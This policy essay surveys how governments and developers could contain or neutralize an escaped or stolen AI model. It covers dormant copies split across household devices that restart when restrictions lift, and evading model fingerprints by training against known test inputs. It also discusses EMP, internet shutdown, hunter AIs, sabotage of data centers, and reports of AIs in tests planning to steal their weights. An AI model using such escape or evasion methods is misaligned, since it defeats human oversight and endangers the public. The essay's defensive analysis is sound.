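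The best time to act is what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, when a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up spare copies. At that point the system still depends on a few machines that responders can identify, so a Class 0 or Class 1 response might be enough.

Dormant copies are the main obstacle to ending containment. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news reports that governments are lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment too early "resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions".

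Nobody has shown an agent doing this. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that running a large model across household devices would be extremely slow. But the devices would only have to store the pieces of the model until the program could copy them to a proper server, which makes the scenario more plausible. An agent wouldn't need to plan it, because an ordinary backup could reinfect a machine weeks after responders had cleaned it.

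The framework offers few tested ways to neutralize a rogue AI. It discusses an AI built to hunt the rogue one, and programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power. Both ideas come from RAND's Michael Vermeer and remain hypothetical. Replacing all the affected computers and network equipment would be more certain to work but enormously expensive. Responders could also leave some restrictions in place indefinitely.

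Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, arguing that a response should still work when both are poor. This argument is reasonable for containment, because officials can close a cloud region without knowing which of its servers are running the model. It is much less convincing for neutralization, because somebody has to judge whether any copies are left before officials lift the restrictions.

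### The chance of missing one

If responders find each copy independently with probability *p*, the chance that they find all *n* copies is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of finding every copy = pⁿ

If a search has an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, it has about a 37% chance of finding all of them when there are 100 copies, and about a 0.004% chance when there are 1,000. To have a 90% chance of finding all 1,000, responders would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one.

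Real searches tend to miss copies in groups. For example, a network scan that can't detect disconnected drives will miss every copy stored on them. The search is more likely to find every copy if there are no such drives, but if there are some, it may miss dozens of copies instead of one or two.

Responders also won't know how many copies there were, but they could estimate the number with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one search finds 60 copies and a second, independent search finds 50, of which 40 were already on the first list. The second search found two-thirds of the copies on that list. If it also found two-thirds of all copies, the total is about 75. Together the two searches found 70, so about five are still missing. The estimate will be too low if there are copies that neither search could detect, such as one on a drive in a safe.

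Missing one copy matters most if that copy can spread, because it could replace the ones responders took down. If it can't spread, responders may reasonably accept that a few copies remain and keep watching for them.

### Not knowing who is behind an attack

Responders may have to act before they know that a runaway AI is involved. RAND explored this in Robot Insurgency, an exercise it ran four times in 2025 with different participants (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played senior US officials advising the president. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had done it. The scenario then jumped ahead a week, and participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

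Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, since it would be very hard to mobilize against China while asking it to help search its data centers.

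Participants looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. They settled on strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data center also preserves evidence of who is behind the attack, so it is a good first step even when officials disagree about that.

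Participants felt they lacked much of what they would need next. They wanted a team that could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model and trace its origin, and noted that most people with those skills work for private companies. They also wanted a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, communication lines that a rogue AI could not have compromised, and a response plan written in advance. In every run, they said it would help to have a private channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis began.

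The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. Participants also got the answer after a week, which real responders might not.

In July 2026, Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI matched the attack to its own records. If the agents had been running on stolen weights, no developer would have had those records. A fingerprint might then have shown that the model was OpenAI's, but not who was running it. That could worsen a crisis, because a foreign government might take the use of an American model as proof of an American attack.

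### Copies in countries that won't help

US judges can authorize the FBI to clean infected computers across the United States, but not abroad. Sekoia found PlugX malware in more than 170 countries and offered to help each government remove it from machines on its territory. By the end of 2024, it had helped ten governments do so. Many governments lacked a clear legal basis for changing files on private computers, even when the malware was harming their own citizens.

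Some governments refuse to help. The US charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the GameOver Zeus botnet and offered a $3 million reward, but Russia did not hand him over. Responders could still disrupt the botnet because most of the infected computers were outside Russia. They could do much less about a model running entirely on servers inside Russia.

Other countries can block traffic from those servers, cancel internet addresses that their own companies control and cut off payments. These measures limit what the copies can do outside the host country but leave them running. Gruetzemacher notes that the remaining choice is between coordinating with the other state and violating its sovereignty. An intelligence agency might be able to break in and delete the weights. But it could miss a backup, and the other government might interpret the intrusion as an attack, particularly if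 it didn't believe that an AI had escaped.

A government's willingness to help probably depends on who controls the copies. If no one controls them and they are spreading, they threaten computers in its own country too, so it has a reason to cooperate. But if its own intelligence service stole the weights, it has a strong reason to deny having them.

Cooperation would also mean sharing sensitive information. A foreign government would need a way to recognize the model, such as a fingerprint that compares a suspect model with the original on a set of test inputs. Tang and colleagues found that their fingerprint resisted tampering only while those inputs stayed secret. When an attacker who knew the inputs trained a model against them, its similarity to the original on those inputs fell toward −1, far below the 0.5 needed for a match. A developer could give each government a different set of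 inputs, so that if one government passed its set to the thief, the other sets would stay secret.

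## Internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulse and other last resorts

A government that can't persuade other countries to search for copies might consider measures that work across borders without anyone's permission. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: high-altitude nuclear explosions that damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI programs that would fight the runaway AI. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, chose them because they might reach the whole world and because the United States could conceivably carry them out quickly and alone.

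Because of those two conditions, Vermeer leaves out cutting power to particular data centers, which belongs to graduated containment of the kind Gruetzemacher describes. He also leaves out missile strikes and microwave weapons, which looked hard to use on a global scale. The paper assumes a case far more extreme than any known incident, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and poses an imminent threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government.

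### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

When a nuclear warhead explodes high above the ground, its radiation knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and these produce an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse's very fast component can destroy electronics, and its slow component can damage long power lines. Vermeer focuses on the fast component because it could damage the computers the AI runs on.

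It does so by inducing a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. For a short conductor, the voltage is roughly:

voltage = field strength × length

The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, so a piece of metal one centimeter long can pick up 500 volts, which may be enough to burn out small components attached to it. Devices connected to long cables are more vulnerable. A larger warhead makes little difference, because the field stops growing at about this strength.

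Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, leaving 50 volts on the same centimeter of metal. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are especially well shielded, so the most likely targets could be among the hardest to damage. A copy on an unplugged drive in a metal cabinet would probably survive.

One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of South Korea, gets more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. A tenth of the world's land is about 15 million square kilometers, so covering that much would take about 150. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs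 an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

Vermeer lists four conditions for the plan to make sense. The pulses would have to damage enough equipment, which nobody can confirm without setting one off. The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. The damage would have to be worse for the AI than for the people fighting it, who also need computers, telephones and electricity. Other nuclear powers would have to not strike back, even though the explosions would look to them like the start of a nuclear war.

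Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, and the risk of nuclear retaliation alone is probably enough to rule the option out. If responders know which data centers matter, they can cut the power to them instead.

Some people think far fewer explosions would be enough. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments about whether states would attack each other's AI projects. One is that a small number of high-altitude explosions could set US AI development back by years. The estimates differ partly because they are for different goals. A few explosions might wreck enough of the power grid to halt the training of new models, but destroying existing copies would require strong fields everywhere a copy might be.

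### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central off switch, so Vermeer considers attacking the two systems that direct its traffic, or cutting its physical connections.

| Target | How the shutdown would work | Who would have to take part | What would keep working |
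|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. | The largest networks withdraw all their routes at once, which makes nearly the whole internet unreachable. | Nearly all of the largest networks, most of them probably based outside the United States | Possibly routes through smaller and private networks. Automatic systems might also reverse the change. |
| **Domain names.** A worldwide directory turns names into numerical addresses. | The operators of the 13 root servers at the top of the directory turn them off or make them give false answers. | Twelve organizations: nine in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Most lookups for about a day, from stored copies of the directory. Programs that already have the numerical addresses could continue after that. |
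| **Cables and exchanges.** Networks connect in particular buildings and through undersea cables. | Crews disconnect or destroy the busiest sites. | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private links and many connections within countries |

The domain name system is the easiest part of the internet to shut down because few organizations run its root servers, and all of them are in the United States or friendly countries. But the system exists mainly to save people from remembering numerical addresses. An AI could keep its own list of those addresses, so the shutdown might cause much more trouble for the responders than for the AI.

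Shutting down routing would do more, but Vermeer found no published list of the networks that would have to cooperate. A possible shortcut is to revoke the digital certificates that some networks use to check whether a route is genuine. Five regional registries are at the root of that system, so a government would deal with far fewer organizations. This would affect only networks that reject uncertified routes, and few do. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security program, only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version of the technology.

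The internet's physical connections are fairly concentrated. A 2016 estimate put the share of all internet traffic passing through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, at 50 to 70%. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and large companies also have private ones. Vermeer concludes that nobody could disconnect everything in time.

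Partial disruption could still slow the spread of copies that carry their own weights. If the only remaining link ran at 10 megabits per second, transferring Qwen3.5-122B would take about 26 hours, compared with 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. Responders would have much longer to find each copy before it made another. A slow link would barely affect coordination between copies, though, because the messages they send one another are tiny.

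Even a complete shutdown would leave existing copies of the model in place. Responders would have to find them without the internet, while hospitals, banks and other essential services struggled to operate. Responders also couldn't send deletion commands to infected machines, which is how the FBI removed the PlugX malware.

### Sending AI to fight AI

Vermeer thinks specialized AI programs are somewhat more likely to work, though nobody has built one for this purpose. A cruder version, from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the runaway AI. They would have to break into machines the AI already controlled and keep adapting as it tried to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch, but the AI might find and use it.

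The more ambitious idea is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find copies and delete them. Vermeer warns that it may not be possible for the hunter to defeat an uncontrolled opponent while remaining under control itself. Restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. However, a government could give the hunter whole data centers, while the runaway AI would have only the computers it could steal. That advantage would shrink if a state gave the runaway AI a data center.

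Computer worms provide a small precedent for releasing one program to hunt another. In August 2003, an unknown programmer released Welchia, which entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic while searching for new machines that it clogged many of the networks it was apparently meant to protect. It was a simple program with fixed instructions, and an AI hunter able to change its own methods would be harder to predict.

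Vermeer suggests using the hunters first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses only if everything else fails. The hunters would go first because a shutdown would cut them off from any copies they hadn't reached. Vermeer doubts that even this combination would be enough.

These prospects are poor partly because the United States would have to act alone and at short notice. If governments and network companies agreed on plans before a crisis, they could respond in many places at once and do less damage. Vermeer recommends such planning, more research into other options, and above all preventing the situation from arising.

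### Attacking another state's data centers

If a state has stolen a model and runs it on its own servers, responders at least know who has it. The model's home country could then consider disabling it by force.

The best-known proposal for attacking a rival's AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected states to threaten to sabotage each other's projects if a rival came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

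Their concern was a rival building a new model, but a government could use the same methods against a stolen one. Delaney ranks them from least to most severe, starting with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut a data center's cables. Assassinations of leading researchers are next, followed by missile strikes, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses.

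Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because developing a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. This is a good argument about building models, but it mostly doesn't apply to running a stolen one. Three servers can be enough to run it, and they would fit in an ordinary office building. Attacks on large data centers couldn't plausibly end a state's use of the model, but they could reduce the number of copies it runs at once, which would matter if it wanted thousands of agents working in parallel.

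Backups make the problem worse. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, because developers can return to their last good saved version. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also mentions tabletop exercises in which the United States and China kept making progress on AI despite repeatedly sabotaging each other's projects. A state with a finished model would lose even less time, since it would only have to load another copy onto working servers.

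An attacker would also have to find every copy of the model, which would be harder than monitoring a rival's progress toward superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that even such monitoring is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A country considering even a cyberattack on American data centers would have to take that into account. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. They add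 that leaders might still risk war if they expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that states can reduce it by starting with mild sabotage, talking to each other and making clear what would provoke a stronger response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, finds that a race and a system of sabotage threats would both increase the risk of nuclear escalation, but does not determine which would increase it more.

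Hendrycks and Khoja's defense is less persuasive when the rival already has the model. Sabotage might prevent a rival from finishing a new model, but a government that sabotaged a rival's use of a stolen copy would risk war for an interruption that might last only a few hours. Even for MAIM's original purpose, Delaney estimates only about a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks would slow US AI development by at least six months. Delaney multiplies rough probabilities for three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence first (70%), it acts to prevent this (60%), and the United States backs down (60%).

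A less dangerous approach would be to make the holder distrust the model. Delaney notes that China might plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to use its own models for sensitive work. A developer whose model had been stolen could make a similar claim. Hubinger and colleagues' work on hidden triggers suggests that ordinary safety training might not remove one, so a careful holder would have to take the claim seriously. The bluff would probably discourage military uses more than research, where people can check the model's output before acting on it.

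Other proposals depend less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI development takes. Resilience has the advantage that a country can strengthen its own defenses without knowing where the stolen copy is.

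### Whether anything could stop a much smarter AI

Some people believe that no response would work against an escaped superintelligence. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes this case. It first argues that companies lose revenue when they switch a model off and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warnings. When AIs in tests planned to steal their own weights, for example, companies decided that the AIs were too incompetent to succeed or that the tests were too artificial.

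A smarter AI would have a strong reason to hide its plans until nobody could stop it. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data center or as smaller copies on stolen computers. It would also have anticipated the response, so responders couldn't assume it depended on machines they could switch off.

OpenAI's decision to let a suspicious test continue in June 2026 supports part of this argument, because it is good evidence that companies explain away warnings. However, people who looked could see the agents' activity, and OpenAI could still shut the agents down in July. We can't tell from this incident whether a much more capable system would leave any warnings.

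Rendall and colleagues also argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence, because it could talk them into leaving it on, or hack into critical systems and use them as leverage. They quote researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Responders would then face a state that wanted to protect the AI, and the difficulties of attacking that state's data centers. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence.

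Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. Each time AIvan gains a new ability, Alice and Bob add a defense. They move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment so it doesn't leak signals, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

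Alice and Bob's last defense is a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message. Alice shifts each letter by the next number on the list, and Bob, who has the same list, shifts it back. They never use the list again. Without the list, a scrambled five-letter word could stand for any five-letter word equally well. A smarter attacker gains nothing, because the scrambled text alone doesn't contain enough information to identify the message.

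Some of these limits are firmer than others. Most encryption relies on nobody finding a fast way to solve a particular mathematical problem, and a superintelligence might find one. The one-time pad doesn't have that weakness, but it is impractical for most of what people do online because Alice and Bob must deliver the list safely beforehand. Some physical limits are also firm. A chip's reply to a location check can't travel faster than light, however intelligent the system controlling the chip.

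AIvan could also try to persuade Alice or Bob to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion can fail, and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. Requiring several people to approve an important action makes persuasion harder still. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each defense to slow the AI down or use up some of its resources, and to give people more chances to notice it, but they don't expect perfect protection.

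This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a superintelligence could do anything, but it mostly concerns safeguards that people put in place beforehand. It helps much less once copies have spread, and Vermeer's other paper found no reliable tools for that situation. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that defenses able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one that obeyed a criminal or a hostile state, so they would protect people even when responders couldn't recover a stolen model.

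A runaway AI could also use encryption to keep investigators who seized a drive from recognizing its dormant copies, but destroying the key would still disable those copies.

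## Limiting the harm when copies cannot be stopped

If responders can't recover or destroy every copy of a stolen model, they can still make the remaining copies less useful for doing harm. Software companies, banks, hospitals and governments would do most of this work, and could do much of it without knowing where the copies are.

### The adaptation period

A new AI capability usually appears first in one or two hosted models and becomes widely available later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. In *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, she explains that the buffer starts when somebody first demonstrates the capability, typically at high cost. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged society to prepare for AI's spread. It argued that controlling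 which systems companies build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

In hacking, the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier is short and shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, also put GLM-5.2's hacking skills about four months behind the frontier.

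AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, did so in less than five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it too could build complete attacks on software by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. GLM-5.3's results were close to those of Mythos Preview, with working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

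A theft ends the adaptation period early, at least for the thief. Suppose defenders find a flaw 30 days after a model's launch, spend two weeks checking it and two more writing a fix, and users take another 60 days to install it. If an open-weight model with the same abilities arrives on day 143, roughly the delay between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the flaw will have been closed 25 days earlier, on day 118. But a thief who took the model on day 60 would have 58 days to find and use the flaw. If the thief published the weights, every other attacker would have nearly as long.

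### Early access for defenders: Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*, 2026). About 50 organizations had access at first (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare (Plushcap, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). By October, it had merged Glasswing with another access program and sorted users into three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*).

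Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, in about the first month, partners checking their own software found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reported that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

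Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has been fixed much more slowly. The first four rows below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and the higher figure for fixes comes from its *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| Stage | Flaws in open-source software, November 2026 |
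|---|---|
| Anthropic's models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside reviewers check it | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirm it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reports it to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Maintainers fix it | 217 in Anthropic's public ledger on November 2; 629 in a separate tally on November 30 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed between one in 23 and one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. The two counts probably differ because of how Anthropic keeps its records. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes and its ledger showed 202. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws, or about one in seven, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because the reports were recent. Six months later, the share was no higher, but the later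 count includes minor flaws, which maintainers may reasonably fix last.

The number of flaws also overstates the danger. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers are known to have used only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and is openly skeptical of Glasswing. Its figure could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that they were published and fixed in time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier also complained about the lack of detail and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand.

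### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A software flaw stays open until someone has confirmed it, written a fix and released the fix, and each user has installed it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than it has sped up the other steps. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by 11,813, while the number of fixes recorded in the ledger grew by 15. Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

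Releasing a fix creates a new risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. They can then attack anyone who hasn't updated. A hospital may take months to update a scanner because it has to test the new software first.

Keeping a flaw secret used to give maintainers time to fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. It already allows only seven days if attackers are using the flaw. The number of findings marked as duplicates in its ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in under two months. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own reports, but the increase fits the company's explanation.

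After a theft, the developer's own copy of the model has the same weights as the stolen one, so the software flaws it finds are a good guide to those the thief will find. The developer could run thousands of searches at once on the most widely used software and first report the flaws that were easiest to find. A thief who retrained the model or built a better harness might still find other flaws.

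Some defenses work even against flaws that defenders have not yet found. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that require more than a password, and thorough logs. Dividing a network into sections also limits how far an intruder can get from one machine. These measures are most useful when a thief may already have a private list of flaws.

### DNA orders and other physical bottlenecks

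A model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, but somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter checks at such bottlenecks, particularly on orders for synthetic DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen these orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate suspicious requests. The check works the same way whether the customer's advice came from a stolen model, an open-weight one or a textbook.

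Screening has been largely voluntary. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU, and a US Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would do the same for American sellers. Gruetzemacher thought it unclear whether any of the recent US efforts on biological risks had enough political support to become policy.

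Existing checks on DNA orders also miss dangerous sequences. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft showed that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past screening software. An update then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Benchtop machines are another gap because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without sending each sequence to a seller.

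Compulsory screening would still be worth having, because an attacker would have to find a careless seller or acquire more equipment and skill, and either could expose the plan. Gruetzemacher also suggests monitoring equipment used for bioengineering. If an attack succeeded, sewage testing could reveal the outbreak earlier, and stockpiled masks could slow its spread before there was a vaccine.

### Identity checks against fraud

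A convincing voice or face is no longer good evidence of who is calling. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, who looked like senior colleagues, were fake.

A stolen model may make fraudulent messages more persuasive, so the best checks don't rely on anyone spotting them. An employee can end a call and ring back on a number the company already had, and a second person can approve any large payment. Security keys are small devices that work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful and the model still lacks the key needed to log in.

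Defenders can also use AI. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single example, reported by the model's developer. Identity checks also don't protect someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image, because that harm doesn't depend on deceiving a bank or employer.

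### Power, food and medicine when systems fail

Attacks on infrastructure do less damage if people can keep essential services running by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to substations and closed the switches manually, restoring power within hours. Restoration would probably have taken longer on a fully automated grid without trained crews.

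Gruetzemacher wants similar preparation for the harm the response itself could cause, since officials may have to shut down cloud regions or even cut power to contain an AI. He gives priority to food supplies, medicines and electricity, and notes that losing natural gas could be especially dangerous in winter. He leaves much of the detail to future work. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he knows of no state that has acted on their findings.

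Such preparation also affects when officials can act. Gruetzemacher proposes that they use a severe measure only when the incident's damage is at least comparable to the measure's own. If hospitals have generators and pharmacies have several weeks of medicines in stock, a shutdown does less harm, so officials can justify it earlier, when there may be fewer copies. For the power grid, he proposes physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass and a rule that two people must authorize a restart.

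It is hard to persuade anyone to pay for stockpiles and spare equipment that may sit unused. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country would benefit from them even without a catastrophe. He expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, so a country that recovers from them cheaply could eventually gain more from AI than a rival that developed it first. This is a good reason to start preparing before a model is stolen, although his scenarios are hypothetical and don't show how large the benefit would be.

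### What the developer should share after a theft

Defenders can better decide what to fix first if the developer tells them early which model was stolen, what it does well in tests and which kinds of attack to expect. But disclosing this could also warn the thief that investigators are close, or attract criminals who want to buy a copy. While a search is under way, the developer could reasonably brief governments, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure in private. There is much less reason for secrecy once the copy is circulating publicly.

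Sharing a detector is harder, because a thief who got it could alter the copy until the detector no longer flagged it. The developer could instead run the detector itself and let others submit suspicious outputs. That would keep the method private, but it would be slower, and some companies might refuse to send customers' data.

Sharing the stolen model with defenders may help them more than anything else the developer could share. The thief already has it, so withholding it from hospitals and software maintainers leaves them worse equipped than their attacker. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a related argument for GLM-5.3, that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools too. But every new user is another possible source of misuse. In April, for example, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

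Hosted access would let the developer monitor these users and cut them off, whereas publishing the weights would also give the model to every other criminal. Safeguards would be little help, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass those of GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. Many small defenders also lack the harness and computing power that Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* lists as requirements, so a free hosted service would help them more than the weights would.

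Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers take about that long to write one fix for a serious flaw, which leaves users no time to install it before the weights are public. After a theft, a developer should immediately give vetted defenders hosted access, with fewer restrictions on security work, and keep the weights private unless they are already public.

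### Preparing for the spread, or preventing it

Toner argues that using adaptation buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous AI away from everyone who might misuse it. Western security agencies seem to be coming to a similar view about hacking. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they accept they can't restrict AI hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

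People who favor prevention reply that some capabilities help attackers far more than defenders. If a model let a small group make a pandemic virus, defenders would have to stop every attempt, because one success could kill millions of people. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most defenses proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei assume that bad actors don't have the weights. That supports stronger protection of weights, but it also means plans that rely on restricted access need a substitute once a model gets out.

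The evidence on hacking mostly favors preparation. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, said that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This suggests that a widely available model with such skills doesn't cause immediate disaster. But a month is short, victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and some attacks take longer than that to discover. Glasswing's record also shows that a head start is of limited use when maintainers can't fix flaws fast enough. Paying more people to check and fix open-source software would probably help more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

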